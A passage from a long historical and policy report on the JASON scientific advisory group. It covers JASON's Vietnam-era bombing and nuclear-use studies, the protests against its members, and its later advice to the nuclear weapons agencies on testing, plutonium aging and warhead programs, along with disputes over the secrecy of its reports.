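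American forces were much easier targets because they were concentrated in 14 bases. The report estimated that a coordinated strike with about 100 small nuclear weapons would essentially destroy their ability to fight. China did not have enough weapons for this, but the Soviet Union did. Guerrillas might bring a bomb into a base by truck, or into a harbor by sampan and underwater sled. Even a few such attacks would cause very high casualties. Guerrillas elsewhere might then want nuclear weapons too, and the report named the Panama Canal and Tel Aviv as possible targets.

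The report also had a short section on politics, which called the consequences of using nuclear weapons first uniformly bad and possibly catastrophic, but it left out ethics. Weinberg explained after its release that moral arguments would have cast doubt on the report's impartiality, and that readers would have thought themselves equally capable of moral judgment. He said that the analysis was honest, but admitted that the conclusions were pretty much what he had expected. He would not have helped write the report if he had expected different conclusions, for the ethical reasons it left out.

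This matters more than ordinary bias in favor of an expected result. An official reading the report in 1967 could check the fallout arithmetic and see which numbers were guesses, because the report labels them, but could not see that at least one of the four would have stayed out of a study likely to favor nuclear weapons. Knowing that would have been a good reason to get a second opinion, though not to think the calculations were wrong.

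### Did either study change policy?

Neither Dyson nor Weinberg knew whether the nuclear report had any effect. Seymour Deitchman of the Institute for Defense Analyses later said that, to his knowledge, talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam stopped after the report. Gordon MacDonald, the institute's executive vice president at the time, recalled in 1998 that the report had strongly affected Johnson and McNamara. Deitchman and MacDonald were both close to the work, and the report acknowledges Deitchman's help.

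Deitchman's claim is too broad. In 1968, officers planned for possible nuclear use around Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, until President Johnson found out and canceled the planning, according to 19FortyFive. Johnson's reaction is consistent with MacDonald's account, but Johnson may not have needed persuading. According to the report's opening, military experts and the public already widely agreed that the political harm of using nuclear weapons would outweigh the benefit.

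There is better evidence that the bombing study had influence. The Pentagon's historians judged that it had a powerful and perhaps decisive influence on McNamara's thinking. But Johnson did not take its advice, and only two people besides McNamara received copies: the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser. Five years later, the public learned of the scientists' conclusions from the leaked Pentagon Papers.

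### The protests

Other physicists also learned from the leak what their colleagues had been doing. On April 24, 1972, protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where five faculty members worked for JASON, and stayed for four days. In June, scientists in Paris stopped Murray Gell-Mann from lecturing on quarks after he declined to discuss JASON. A summer school in Corsica closed a week early after a similar confrontation with Sidney Drell. In Trieste in September, some 300 people denounced five Jasons as war criminals. Eugene Wigner, one of the five, told the crowd he was flattered. Protesters later clashed with riot police.

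Almost all of the roughly 60 participants at a summer school in Varenna, Italy, signed a statement condemning scientists who had willingly helped the war effort. American physicists were less willing to sign. When the statement circulated at a conference near Chicago, only 21 of more than 700 people signed it, and most of those were European.

Some Jasons faced threats as well as speeches. In a letter to SESPA, Lewis refused to correct the group's list of members and said that a family had received anonymous calls threatening to kill its children. SESPA replied that it did not advocate threats but considered them trivial beside the killing in Vietnam. Secrecy made the accusations harder to answer. Weinberg (2003), in *Making the Case Against Calamity*, recalled that the nuclear report's title had become public but its contents had not, so people naturally took it for a plan to use the weapons.

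### Inside or outside

SESPA's main charge was that Jasons criticized the government's means but never its ends. They had advised against bombing the North because it wasn't working, and had accepted the Pentagon's aims as part of the job. The group's best evidence was the leaked minutes of a 1967 JASON seminar on fighting insurgents in Thailand. According to the minutes, Gell-Mann asked whether researchers could find out how more police, or "ear cutting", affected villagers' attitudes. Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), a statement by anti-war academics in New York, applied the same criticism to the barrier, arguing that JASON's independence was not worth much if it could oppose the bombing only by inventing a more effective substitute.

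The nuclear report, which SESPA could not have read, partly supports this view, because even scientists who were morally appalled by a weapon thought they had to argue that it wouldn't work. But if the report helped keep nuclear weapons out of the war, its argument about means did enormous good, whatever its readers thought about Vietnam.

SESPA had less support for its claim that JASON had contributed decisively to prolonging the war. It wrote in its own pamphlet that a pail of urine could fool one type of detector and that North Vietnam brought tanks south in 1972 despite Igloo White. SESPA argued that automation nevertheless let the government keep fighting with fewer American soldiers, and so with less opposition at home. This is plausible, but the pamphlet does not separate the effect of the sensors from that of the bombing and other American firepower.

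The Jasons' usual defense was that the government would do worse without them. Drell said that it needed critics on the inside as well as the outside. Goldberger pointed to the members who had fought the Pentagon's missile defense plans and whose credentials made their opposition believable. But when SESPA asked why the group had not stopped missiles with multiple warheads, he called JASON's advice "a one percent effect". He also said that working at high levels of government was very seductive.

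The protesters had an alternative in the unofficial tribunal on American war crimes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell had organized. The physicists Jean-Pierre Vigier and Marcello Cini studied fragmentation bombs for the tribunal. They concluded, and could say publicly, that the bombs mainly killed people and did little damage to concrete or steel. The tribunal didn't stop the bombing either, but Ienna and Turchetti credit it with strengthening European governments' opposition to the war, while noting that some scholars have called its verdicts biased.

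The astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter left JASON because he wanted no association with the government while it was doing such bad things. In the same interview, Dyson agreed that Weinberg and the physicist Francis Low had also resigned. He respected Salpeter's decision, but he had concluded from his wartime work for Britain's Bomber Command that the worse the government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. Glaser told SESPA that the 1966 study had been "a con job", in which officials used the scientists technically but didn't listen to them. He took no further part in JASON's work but did not resign, because he wanted to keep his security clearance in case he returned to government service.

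## Did JASON tell the nuclear weapons agencies things they did not want to hear?

JASON did so several times, usually after Congress had ordered an agency to seek its advice. Between 1995 and 2009, it reported that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without small nuclear tests and that the plutonium in most of them would last more than a century. It also found that nobody could yet vouch for a proposed replacement warhead, and that the existing ones could stay in service for decades. Each finding weakened the case for something that the weapons laboratories, the NNSA or the Pentagon wanted. In November 2019, JASON urged the NNSA to start making plutonium pits as soon as possible. The timing looks bad because the NNSA was already planning to do that and was paying to keep JASON in business.

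Three laboratories do most of the NNSA's technical work and are involved in all of these disputes. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts of the warheads, and Sandia designs the electronics and other non-nuclear parts. Before the NNSA existed, the Energy Department oversaw them directly.

### Nuclear testing, 1995

The United States had stopped testing before JASON weighed in. A 1992 law suspended tests for nine months and required them to end completely by September 1996 if other countries had also stopped. In between, it allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific safety or reliability problems. In the spring of 1993, the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, to approve all 15, and she called in outside experts. One of them, the physicist von Hippel, recalls in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that he doubted the technical case. Sidney Drell,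 the Jason who would later lead the 1995 study, favored the tests because he thought a test-ban treaty would need the laboratory directors' support to get through the Senate.

O'Leary decided against the tests, and President Clinton agreed, although the secretaries of defense and state did not. Von Hippel remembers Sandia's director saying, in effect, that the laboratories could accept this if they got as much money for not testing as they had received for testing. That was the origin of the stewardship program, in which the laboratories check warheads with experiments and computer simulations.

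By 1995 the remaining dispute was over very small tests. Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, explained the laboratories' position in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*. Tests of up to one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, would have let them do most of what they needed. A 500-ton limit would have made the tests less useful, and a 100-ton limit less useful still. At a conference that spring with Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, most people wanted a limit of a few hundred tons, and the Pentagon asked Clinton for 500 tons.

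The Energy Department asked JASON how much nuclear tests of each size would add to confidence in the existing warheads. Garwin (1995) wrote in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* that Drell brought in four veterans of the weapons laboratories as full authors. Two of them had long experience designing primaries, the fission bombs that set off the main stage of a hydrogen bomb.

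The answer depended on a process called boosting. Shortly before a primary goes off, the weapon injects deuterium and tritium gas into the hollow pit. Fission heats the gas until it fuses, and the fusion releases neutrons that cause much more fission. A 500-ton test is just large enough to show the gas igniting and starting to burn. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, accepted that such a test could give some confidence in a primary rebuilt to replace aging parts. But the laboratories would be rebuilding primaries for decades, so the tests would have to continue just as long, and the treaty would no longer be comprehensive. A few years of tests would improve the computer codes without showing whether a part made later would work.

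Smaller tests were less useful. A 100-ton explosion was a partial and possibly misleading guide to performance. Hydronuclear tests, with a nuclear yield below four pounds of TNT, required such drastic changes to the primary that they would reveal little about the real one. And if an existing design developed a serious flaw, a useful test of the fix would need a yield of more than 10 kilotons, so the Pentagon's 500-ton allowance would not have been enough for that either.

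JASON found that a permanent test ban was consistent with a reliable arsenal, provided the United States could withdraw if its supreme national interest required it. The finding assumed that the country would not develop new designs and would pay steadily for stewardship. Drell briefed senior officials in July, and on August 4 a senator read an excerpt from the summary on the Senate floor to support $50 million for hydronuclear testing. Garwin complained that the senator had taken it out of context. The department released the full summary that day.

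A week later Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty that permitted no yield. Cornwell (1995), in *US backs end to nuclear testing*, thought the experts' report seemed to have decided the matter, and Finkbeiner also credits it with allowing the administration to sign the treaty. Hecker gives more weight to a meeting at which General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the laboratory directors whether they absolutely had to test. Hecker replied that he could not say yes, but could not promise that the weapons would stay reliable without tests. He believed a yes would have led the general to recommend testing. Clinton also wanted to lead on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. JASON probably made it easier for a president who already leaned toward a complete ban to refuse the Pentagon.

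Opponents called the study political. In a September 1995 speech in the Congressional Record, a senator called its conclusions "generally preordained" and said that testing was not JASON's area of expertise. The second charge is weak, given who wrote the study. The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* observed that Drell, the study's chairman, had defended testing as late as 1992. Heritage meant this as a criticism, but it makes a preordained result less likely.

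JASON disappointed the Pentagon and the laboratories, but not O'Leary, whose department had commissioned the study. Its endorsement of stewardship was also useful to the laboratories when they asked for money. The United States signed the treaty in September 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

### How plutonium ages

Because the NNSA cannot test old warheads by exploding them, it has to predict how their materials age. The plutonium in the pit has caused the most argument. Conventional explosives squeeze the pit until a chain reaction starts, and the energy from this first stage compresses the second. Modest deterioration of the pit could therefore make the whole weapon fail, because the second stage fails completely if the first produces too little energy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*.

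Most of the metal is plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,100 years. The share that decays in t years is 1 − 2^(−t/24,100). Over 50 years that is 0.14 percent, or about one atom in 700, a loss of fuel that hardly matters.

Each decay damages the metal around it. The plutonium nucleus emits a fast helium nucleus and becomes uranium, which recoils. Together they knock roughly 2,000 neighboring atoms out of place. One plutonium atom in 700 decays over 50 years, which works out to about three displacements for every atom in the pit. The helium also stays in the metal and can form tiny bubbles, and the uranium is an impurity.

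Annealing repairs most of that damage: displaced atoms move through the solid metal and settle back into regular positions. Without it, a 50-year-old pit would be in poor shape. The repair is incomplete, because annealing does not remove the helium or the new elements and can leave some defects behind.

The mix of isotopes changes too. Plutonium-241 makes up only about 0.5 percent of the alloy, but its half-life is 14.4 years, so within 50 years about nine-tenths of it turns into americium, which is less likely to fission. Physicists can calculate this effect accurately, and JASON found in 2006 that if decay were the only problem, pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years.

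Structural changes are harder to predict. Most pits use a crystal form of plutonium that is stable at room temperature only because it contains a little gallium. This form differs in volume from a denser one by nearly 20 percent, so a large shift from one to the other would change the pit's shape and behavior. Another worry was void swelling, in which radiation opens holes inside a metal, as happens in nuclear reactors. JASON found that the crystal changes were slow and that nobody had seen void swelling in this alloy.

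The laboratories turn all this into a lifetime by comparing two numbers. The margin, M, is how far the primary's expected yield exceeds the minimum needed to set off the second stage. The uncertainty, U, is how wrong that figure might be. A warhead is acceptable while M is greater than U. If aging reduces the margin by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is

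T = (M₀ − U₀) / S,

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit. Take an invented warhead with a margin of 10 units, an uncertainty of 4, and a loss of 0.03 units a year. Its pit lasts 200 years. Cut the starting margin to 5 and the same plutonium lasts only 33 years.

A short "pit lifetime" can thus mean that the design has little margin, and adding boost gas can lengthen the lifetime without changing the plutonium. It can also mean that scientists do not know S well, because U then grows with time and shortens the calculated lifetime, even if the metal is fine. Much of the later dispute is about this kind of uncertainty.

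### The 100-year finding

In the early 2000s the NNSA wanted to resume producing pits, and its argument rested largely on an estimated pit lifetime of 45 years, according to Tri-Valley CAREs. The disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico asked Senator Jeff Bingaman to require an independent review. Bingaman got the requirement into the defense bill for fiscal year 2004, and the NNSA eventually hired JASON to do it.

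JASON reviewed evidence that Los Alamos and Livermore had gathered from old underground tests with pits of different ages, from laboratory experiments and from simulations. Some experiments used plutonium spiked with plutonium-238, an isotope that decays much faster and so causes decades' worth of damage in a few years. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007) concluded that most types of primary had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" and that there were clear ways to add margin for the rest.

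The laboratories' own minimum lifetime for most pits was 85 years, according to the NNSA statement that Arms Control Wonk (2006) reproduced. The two figures do not conflict, since both are minimums, and either one weakened an argument based on 45 years. The NNSA published the result but correctly pointed out that high explosives, uranium parts and undiscovered defects could also limit a warhead's life. However, none of those problems created the need for a pit factory that short-lived plutonium would have.

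Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal* credits the finding with greatly reducing the pressure to resume large-scale production for some time. Livermore scientists later tested samples that had reached an equivalent age of 150 years and reported in 2012 that the samples were still aging gracefully. The Los Alamos Study Group, another disarmament group, has posted their article.

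JASON had also listed what it did not know. In slow laboratory tests, old plutonium was stronger than new plutonium, but no one could say whether this mattered in an implosion, where the metal deforms extremely fast. Hemley and colleagues recommended more experiments on this and on artificially aged samples, and predicted that the remaining work would probably take much less effort than the laboratories had put in over the previous three to five years. In 2019 JASON criticized the laboratories for giving aging research too little priority and did not mention its earlier prediction.

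### The replacement warhead

The laboratories could also deal with uncertainty by designing warheads with larger margins. In 1993 they had argued that their existing warheads would be hard to maintain without testing because the designs got so much yield out of so little weight. In 2004 the government launched the Reliable Replacement Warhead program to develop a design that would be safer and easier to build. The laboratories would have to certify the design, or formally vouch for it, without ever testing it in a nuclear explosion.

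The long pit lifetimes made the program look less necessary, as the American Physical Society noted in 2007. Lawmakers had also asked JASON in 2006 to review whether the new warhead was feasible. JASON's unclassified summary, which the Arms Control Association dates to August 2007, said that "certification is not yet assured." Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007) quoted passages in which the members wanted new experiments, better computer models and a clearer account of how the results related to old test explosions. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work* reported that they also had concerns about a feature meant to make a stolen bomb useless.

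The NNSA announced the review under the headline *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* (2007). Its administrator, Thomas D'Agostino, was pleased that JASON thought the agency was on the right track, according to *Report reviews warhead design* (2007), a news story reposted by LANL: The Rest of the Story. A few months later, the agency's budget request for certification research treated the same review as a critique that it needed money to answer, as the arms control blog Nukes of Hazard (2008) pointed out. Both readings can be true, since a project can follow sound principles and still be far from proving its case, but the NNSA emphasized whichever one helped at the time.

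Both uses of JASON's review went beyond its scope. Nobody had asked the members to compare the new warhead with extending the lives of the old ones, and they had not seen enough material to judge cost or schedule, so they did not reject the program. Finkbeiner says that a JASON study helped to doom it, which is fair, but the study was not the only cause. Congress was already resisting the Bush administration's plan to raise spending on the project from $36 million to $89 million. By 2008, von Hippel writes, most people in the nuclear weapons establishment had concluded that they understood the existing designs well enough to maintain them without tests.

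### Life extension and the directors' letters

Senior officials still wanted replacement warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades* identified Defense Secretary Robert Gates as the most prominent advocate in 2009, and the Federation of American Scientists listed the NNSA, the laboratories and Strategic Command as supporters too. The alternative was life extension, in which technicians replace worn parts with nearly identical ones. A House subcommittee requested a study of whether these small changes, combined with aging, were gradually making the warheads harder to certify.

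JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found no evidence that changes from aging and earlier life extension work had increased the risk to certification. The laboratories could extend warhead lifetimes by decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence" by continuing to use their existing methods. Replacement did have one advantage, because putting certain new safety and security features inside the nuclear package of a missile warhead would require either new components or components from other warheads. JASON also warned that the program for inspecting stockpile weapons was becoming inadequate, and that unstable funding and low morale threatened the expertise on which every option depended.

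In *JASON LEP Study* (2009), the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis wrote that warhead replacement was dead, "Or it should be." The NNSA endorsed JASON's recommendations but said that some findings conveyed a "different perspective" when read outside the classified report. In December, Representative Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked the three laboratory directors for their views. They replied in January 2010, and Turner released the letters in March.

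Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary* quotes from all three. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos generally agreed with JASON but said that people had misinterpreted some findings, especially from the summary. George Miller of Livermore thought that, without the fuller classified discussion, the findings understated the difficulties and risks of maintaining the weapons. These are complaints about emphasis, and outsiders cannot fully check them because they depend on the classified text. Both directors ran warhead design laboratories and had an interest in the answer, but they also knew the weapons better than almost anyone.

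Hunter (2010), the Sandia director, objected more specifically that JASON had written about whole warheads but studied only the nuclear package. The rest of a warhead contains electronics and other parts that age and become obsolete, and Hunter argued that changes to those parts did affect confidence. Sandia did not believe that the stockpile could last for decades without modern replacements for them. JASON had left itself open to this criticism, because a footnote in its summary defined "warhead" to include the associated non-nuclear parts.

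The Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* argued that none of the letters contradicted JASON's main finding. That is right about the plutonium and the rest of the nuclear package, but it overstates Hunter's agreement with JASON. He wrote that one of the main findings did not apply to non-nuclear parts or to complete warheads. Still, he was not defending the replacement warhead. Life extensions already involved replacing non-nuclear parts, and Hunter wanted the new parts, which Sandia would design, to be modern.

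All three directors agreed with JASON about inspections and unstable funding, and this part of the advice was well received. The Obama administration asked for $7 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2011, almost 10 percent more than the year before. It also adopted a policy of refurbishing and reusing old components where possible. *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) reports that in July the directors told a Senate committee they were comfortable with the policy, although 10 of their predecessors had raised concerns.

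JASON did not always side against the agency. In 2012 Congress asked JASON to review the life extension of the B61 bomb, a project with many critics. *JASON on the B61 Life Extension Program* (Young 2013), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the assessment relatively positive.

### The 2019 letter and the 2026 summary

In 2018 a Senate committee wanted JASON to assess the NNSA's research on plutonium aging. The full assignment was too big for one summer, so the agency, JASON and committee staff agreed to start with a short update and decide later whether to do more. The update was a two-page letter dated November 23, 2019, with a classified appendix. NNSA (2020) sent the update to Congress the following April and said the agency agreed with all of it.

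JASON wrote that aging posed no "impending issues" for the stockpile. But experiments over the previous decade had found changes in old plutonium, and the computer codes might not be valid for pits of that age. JASON also said the laboratories had not given research on aging enough priority. It urged the NNSA to re-establish pit production "as expeditiously as possible" while the research continued, and this recommendation has mattered most since.

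The reason it gave was the time needed to rebuild factories and skills. Even in the best case, the stockpile would include some 80-year-old pits before new ones could replace them. A rough calculation supports this. Most of today's pits date from the 1980s and will turn 80 in the 2060s. The NNSA was planning to make 80 pits a year from 2030, which would yield about 2,800 by 2065, fewer than the roughly 3,700 warheads in the stockpile. But an 80-year-old pit is no problem if the 2006 minimum of 100 years still holds. The urgency makes sense only if JASON had become less sure of that number, as its warning about the codes implies.

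The letter still provides little support for a large program. The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* (2020) called it "conclusory" and not JASON's most illuminating work. The letter contains no pit lifetimes, measurements, or view on how many pits the country needs each year.

Congress ordered the fuller study in its fiscal year 2024 budget. JASON finished it in March 2026, and the NNSA released an unclassified summary in August after first withholding it. By then the laboratories had completed five years of a ten-year research plan. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported that tests before 2010 had shown no degradation relevant to performance, but that later tests had shown some aging effects. The changes were gradual and did "not call into question present weapons performance."

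The summary gives no lifetime for any pit. Updated estimates are due by fiscal year 2030, and JASON wants new experiments done before then, including ones that compress plutonium with explosives without starting a chain reaction. It also warned against relying on statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes. On pit production, JASON no longer used the phrase "as expeditiously as possible" but wrote that the NNSA must prioritize these experiments "along with establishing pit production capabilities that may be needed" to deal with future aging.

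Both sides in the pit debate can therefore quote JASON. The NNSA has cited aging to justify production, and it wrote in its 2026 draft environmental study that many aging pits will need replacing "in the coming years." Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, argued in 2021 that the laboratory could not prove either that the old pits would fail or that they would work, and that making new ones immediately would remove the question. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), which quotes both statements, says Mason has also cited the 2019 letter.

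Critics emphasize JASON's findings on current performance. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production*, Dylan Spaulding said the new study confirmed that aging does not threaten the integrity of the stockpile. The introduction to Spaulding and Asplund's Bulletin article says the NNSA is trying to fix a problem that elite scientists say does not exist. JASON instead said that the problem was not affecting weapons now, and that the country should be able to make pits in case it did later. Nuclear Watch New Mexico also overstates its case when it says there has been little if any change since 2006. In 2006 JASON gave a minimum lifetime and reported no harmful aging, while in 2026 it reported some aging and declined to give a number.

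Neither document settles how many pits to make or how quickly. The NNSA plans to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant in South Carolina, to meet a requirement that Congress set in 2019. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) reports that the new plant has a provisional cost of $25 billion and is expected to be complete between late 2031 and mid-2035. Trump administration officials have expressed confidence that Los Alamos could make 100 pits by 2028. A reader could accept everything in the 2026 summary and still support either all of these plans or a much smaller operation.

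Aging may not be the main reason for the program. Nuclear Watch New Mexico says that all the planned pits are for new-design weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group (2023), which also opposes production, agrees that aging is not the main reason, but it does not think anyone can claim to know that pits last 100 years or more.

### Did NNSA money soften the advice?

The timing of the 2019 letter gives grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon dropped JASON that spring, and the NNSA took over the contract through January 2020. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 19* reported that the NNSA was considering a longer arrangement but had not committed to one. JASON was then doing three studies for the agency, including one on plutonium aging. It delivered its letter about two months before the contract was due to end. The NNSA wanted to make pits and could decide whether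 to keep paying for JASON.

The main evidence that the NNSA did not buy JASON's answer is scientific. The 2026 summary dates the first observed aging effects to the years after 2010, so JASON had reasons to be more cautious in 2019 than in 2006. According to GAO (2024), the auditing office of Congress, a separate advisory committee complained in 2018, before JASON needed rescuing, that the NNSA was giving aging research too little priority. This supports the letter's criticism of the research program more strongly than its advice on production. However, the NNSA had commissioned that committee's report too.

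JASON's earlier record also counts in its favor. The NNSA also sponsored the studies of 2006, 2007 and 2009, and JASON gave it unwelcome answers in all three. But another agency held JASON's umbrella contract in those years, so JASON could risk annoying the NNSA. In 2026 it again had a contract through the Pentagon, and it again recommended a production capability, though in milder language. If dependence on the NNSA had been the only reason for the 2019 advice, JASON should have dropped the recommendation. It may have softened the wording because it felt freer, or because it had five more years of data and the NNSA was already building the capability.

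The wording of the assignment probably had more influence than the money. The NNSA took production for granted when it asked JASON what prudent steps it could take "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability." JASON could have challenged that assumption but did not, just as it had accepted the Energy Department's favorable questions about stewardship in 1994. The Senate had asked for an assessment of aging research, so the assumption about production seems to have been added when the NNSA and JASON agreed on the details.

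Financial pressure may have influenced the letter, but the public evidence does not prove it, and the new data and a loaded question can together explain the letter without it. Several documents could change that judgment. The classified appendix would show whether the data justified the urgency. Earlier drafts would show whether the sentence on production got stronger or weaker, and dated correspondence would show whether the parties agreed on the question before or after the NNSA took over the contract. Knowing who did the work would also help. The 2006 report lists 13 authors, but according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020), only Gordon Long, the MITRE manager who ran the JASON office, signed the 2019 letter.

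## Who decides whether JASON's findings are published?

The sponsor decides, because it owns the finished report and can publish, shelve or ignore it. The NNSA therefore decides whether to release the classified appendix to the 2019 plutonium letter.

Some sponsors want their reports read. In 2019 the National Science Foundation asked for an unclassified report on whether other countries were exploiting the openness of American university research, so that academics could discuss it. In August 2020 JASON took on a study without a sponsor, assessing how universities could restart on-site research during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both reports are in the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a public collection of more than 100 studies.

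The Federation of American Scientists puts the unclassified share of JASON's reports at about half, the top of the range that Finkbeiner's estimate implies. The Federation (2020) also described most of JASON's output as "classified or otherwise restricted". Both statements can be true because agencies also withhold many unclassified reports.

### Unclassified but not public

Officials classify a document when they judge that disclosing it would damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then read it. Much of JASON's work belongs in this category because it deals with warhead designs and spy satellites.

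An agency can put a distribution statement on the cover of an unclassified report to specify who may have a copy. But if an outsider requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency must release it unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. Even then, the agency must release any parts that the exemption does not cover and that it can reasonably separate from the rest. Agencies have repeatedly cited the fifth exemption in response to requests for JASON reports. This exemption covers memos within and between agencies, and includes a "deliberative-process privilege" for advice that an agency receives before it makes a decision.

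JASON's legal position is therefore a little odd. It can keep its meetings closed because it is probably a contractor's panel rather than a government committee, yet an agency that asks outside consultants for advice can treat their report as an internal memo.

In August 2009 the Pentagon's research office used the privilege to withhold most of a 60-page unclassified JASON report on the Pentagon's basic research. According to the Federation of American Scientists, JASON had found that independent experts did not generally review the research critically, and that careers in the Pentagon's laboratories were not attractive enough to recruit and keep the best young scientists. The office described the withheld passages as subjective opinions that it was still evaluating. The Federation's collection now includes a May 2009 JASON study of the same subject, presumably the same report.

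The Pentagon has also used other exemptions. In January 2015 Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists requested JASON reports from 2013 and 2014 that the Federation's *Secrecy and Security News* (2021) describes as unclassified. Six years later the Department of Defense (2021) replied that it had found 528 pages and would release none of them, citing a law that protects technical data with military or space uses. The Pentagon's JASON program manager made the decision.

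Asking for a report's release can also lead the government to classify it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this happened to a 2018 report on satellite performance that JASON had written as an unclassified document for the National Reconnaissance Office.

### The 2026 plutonium summary

The best-documented dispute is over the latest plutonium study, which Congress ordered. JASON dated its two-page unclassified summary March 25, 2026. A distribution statement on the cover, dated January 29, limited the summary to the NNSA and its contractors on the grounds of "Critical Technology". Lawyers for opponents of the new pit plants believed the NNSA had been holding the summary since the end of 2025. They may have been right about an earlier version, since JASON gave the study a 2025 report number.

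The timing mattered because the NNSA was taking public comments until July 16 on a draft environmental study of its plans for making pits. Nuclear Watch New Mexico pointed out that the draft cited aging as a reason not to rely only on the more than 15,000 old pits in storage.

Savannah River Site Watch, a watchdog group in South Carolina, describes the effort to get the summary before then in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026). On July 6, lawyers for the group and its fellow plaintiffs, who had sued over the environmental review, asked the NNSA in a letter to release the summary immediately. They wrote that the agency had failed to make it public despite requests from members of Congress. The group says the NNSA ignored the letter.

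On July 15, one day before the deadline, the Union of Concerned Scientists published the copy of JASON's summary that the NNSA had sent in response to the group's information request. The NNSA had redacted both pages of text, leaving only the cover and page headings. It cited the fifth exemption and did not claim that the text was classified. In the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing science that ran counter to its program. He argued that the NNSA had every reason to release the study if it supported making pits.

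The NNSA released the summary on August 7, removing only some contact details. Savannah River Site Watch (2026) credits the information requests and a threatened lawsuit for the release. The summary gives no pit lifetimes or test data, so it is hard to see what in it needed protecting. According to Liang, the agency still withheld the main report.

Spaulding's suspicion is reasonable because the summary came out three weeks after the comment period closed, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. The NNSA could have quoted parts of the summary in its favor. Fretwell (2026) reported in *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* that the agency and its critics interpret the summary differently.

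The delay was not unusual either. The NNSA took 135 days to send Congress the 2019 letter, which favored fast production, and the same time to release the 2026 summary. The blank pages are harder to excuse, because the two previous plutonium studies had public summaries and the 2019 letter's advice on production became public once the Federation posted it, as Defense Daily's *JASONs Endorse Fast Start to New Plutonium Pit Complex* reported.

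The NNSA could argue that the privilege covered JASON's advice because the agency was still deciding how to make pits. But the public was commenting on the same decision. Tom Clements, the director of Savannah River Site Watch, filed another comment about the summary on August 13, four weeks late.

### The crop study

The Department of Agriculture gave fuller reasons for withholding an unclassified report. In August 2018 Aftergood asked it for "New Techniques for Evaluating Crop Production", a 133-page JASON study from 2016. USDA (2019) refused to release any of it. The department argued that withholding the advice would protect "free and frank exchange" among its staff, and that releasing proposed policies too early could confuse the public about its position.

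That reasoning is less convincing for a report on measuring crops than it would be for a memo on whether to cut a subsidy, especially since JASON had written the report more than two years earlier and the department did not name any decision it had yet to make. Courts have sometimes asked agencies for more justification. Law360's *DC Circ.s Exploratory Data Ruling Is A Win For Transparency* (2021) reports that a federal appeals court ruled that the privilege did not cover computer model runs by scientists at the US Geological Survey, and that the Survey had offered no evidence of what role the runs played in its decision to publish a study of urban lakes. The ruling probably helps people who want the data and calculations in a JASON report more than those who want its recommendations, which are advice in the ordinary sense.

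Aftergood wrote in April 2019 that his request was under appeal. The crop study has since become public and is in the Federation's collection.

### Havana syndrome

In the crop case, secrecy mainly caused inconvenience, but the State Department's handling of a JASON report on "Havana syndrome" may have affected another scientific inquiry. Starting in 2016, dozens of American diplomats in Cuba and their relatives reported hearing strange noises and then suffering pain, dizziness and trouble concentrating. The State Department asked JASON to investigate, and JASON finished a secret report in November 2018. BuzzFeed News obtained a redacted copy through an information request and published the findings in 2021.

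JASON analyzed recordings linked to eight of the original 21 incidents. It concluded that insects most likely made the sounds and named a species, the Indies short-tailed cricket. It considered microwaves highly unlikely, partly because the Wi-Fi and other electronics in one house kept working during an incident. It did not determine what caused the injuries, though it thought psychological effects might explain important parts of them.

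A National Academies of Sciences panel had also studied the illnesses for the same department and concluded in 2020 that microwaves were the most plausible cause. The department had never given the panel JASON's report and would not tell BuzzFeed why. The panel might have rejected JASON's reasoning. James Lin, a biomedical engineer who favors the microwave explanation, objected in 2021 that an ordinary recorder cannot pick up the sound that microwaves create in a person's head, so the recordings could not have come from real cases. But the two groups should have had this kind of argument in 2020, when it could have improved the panel's report.

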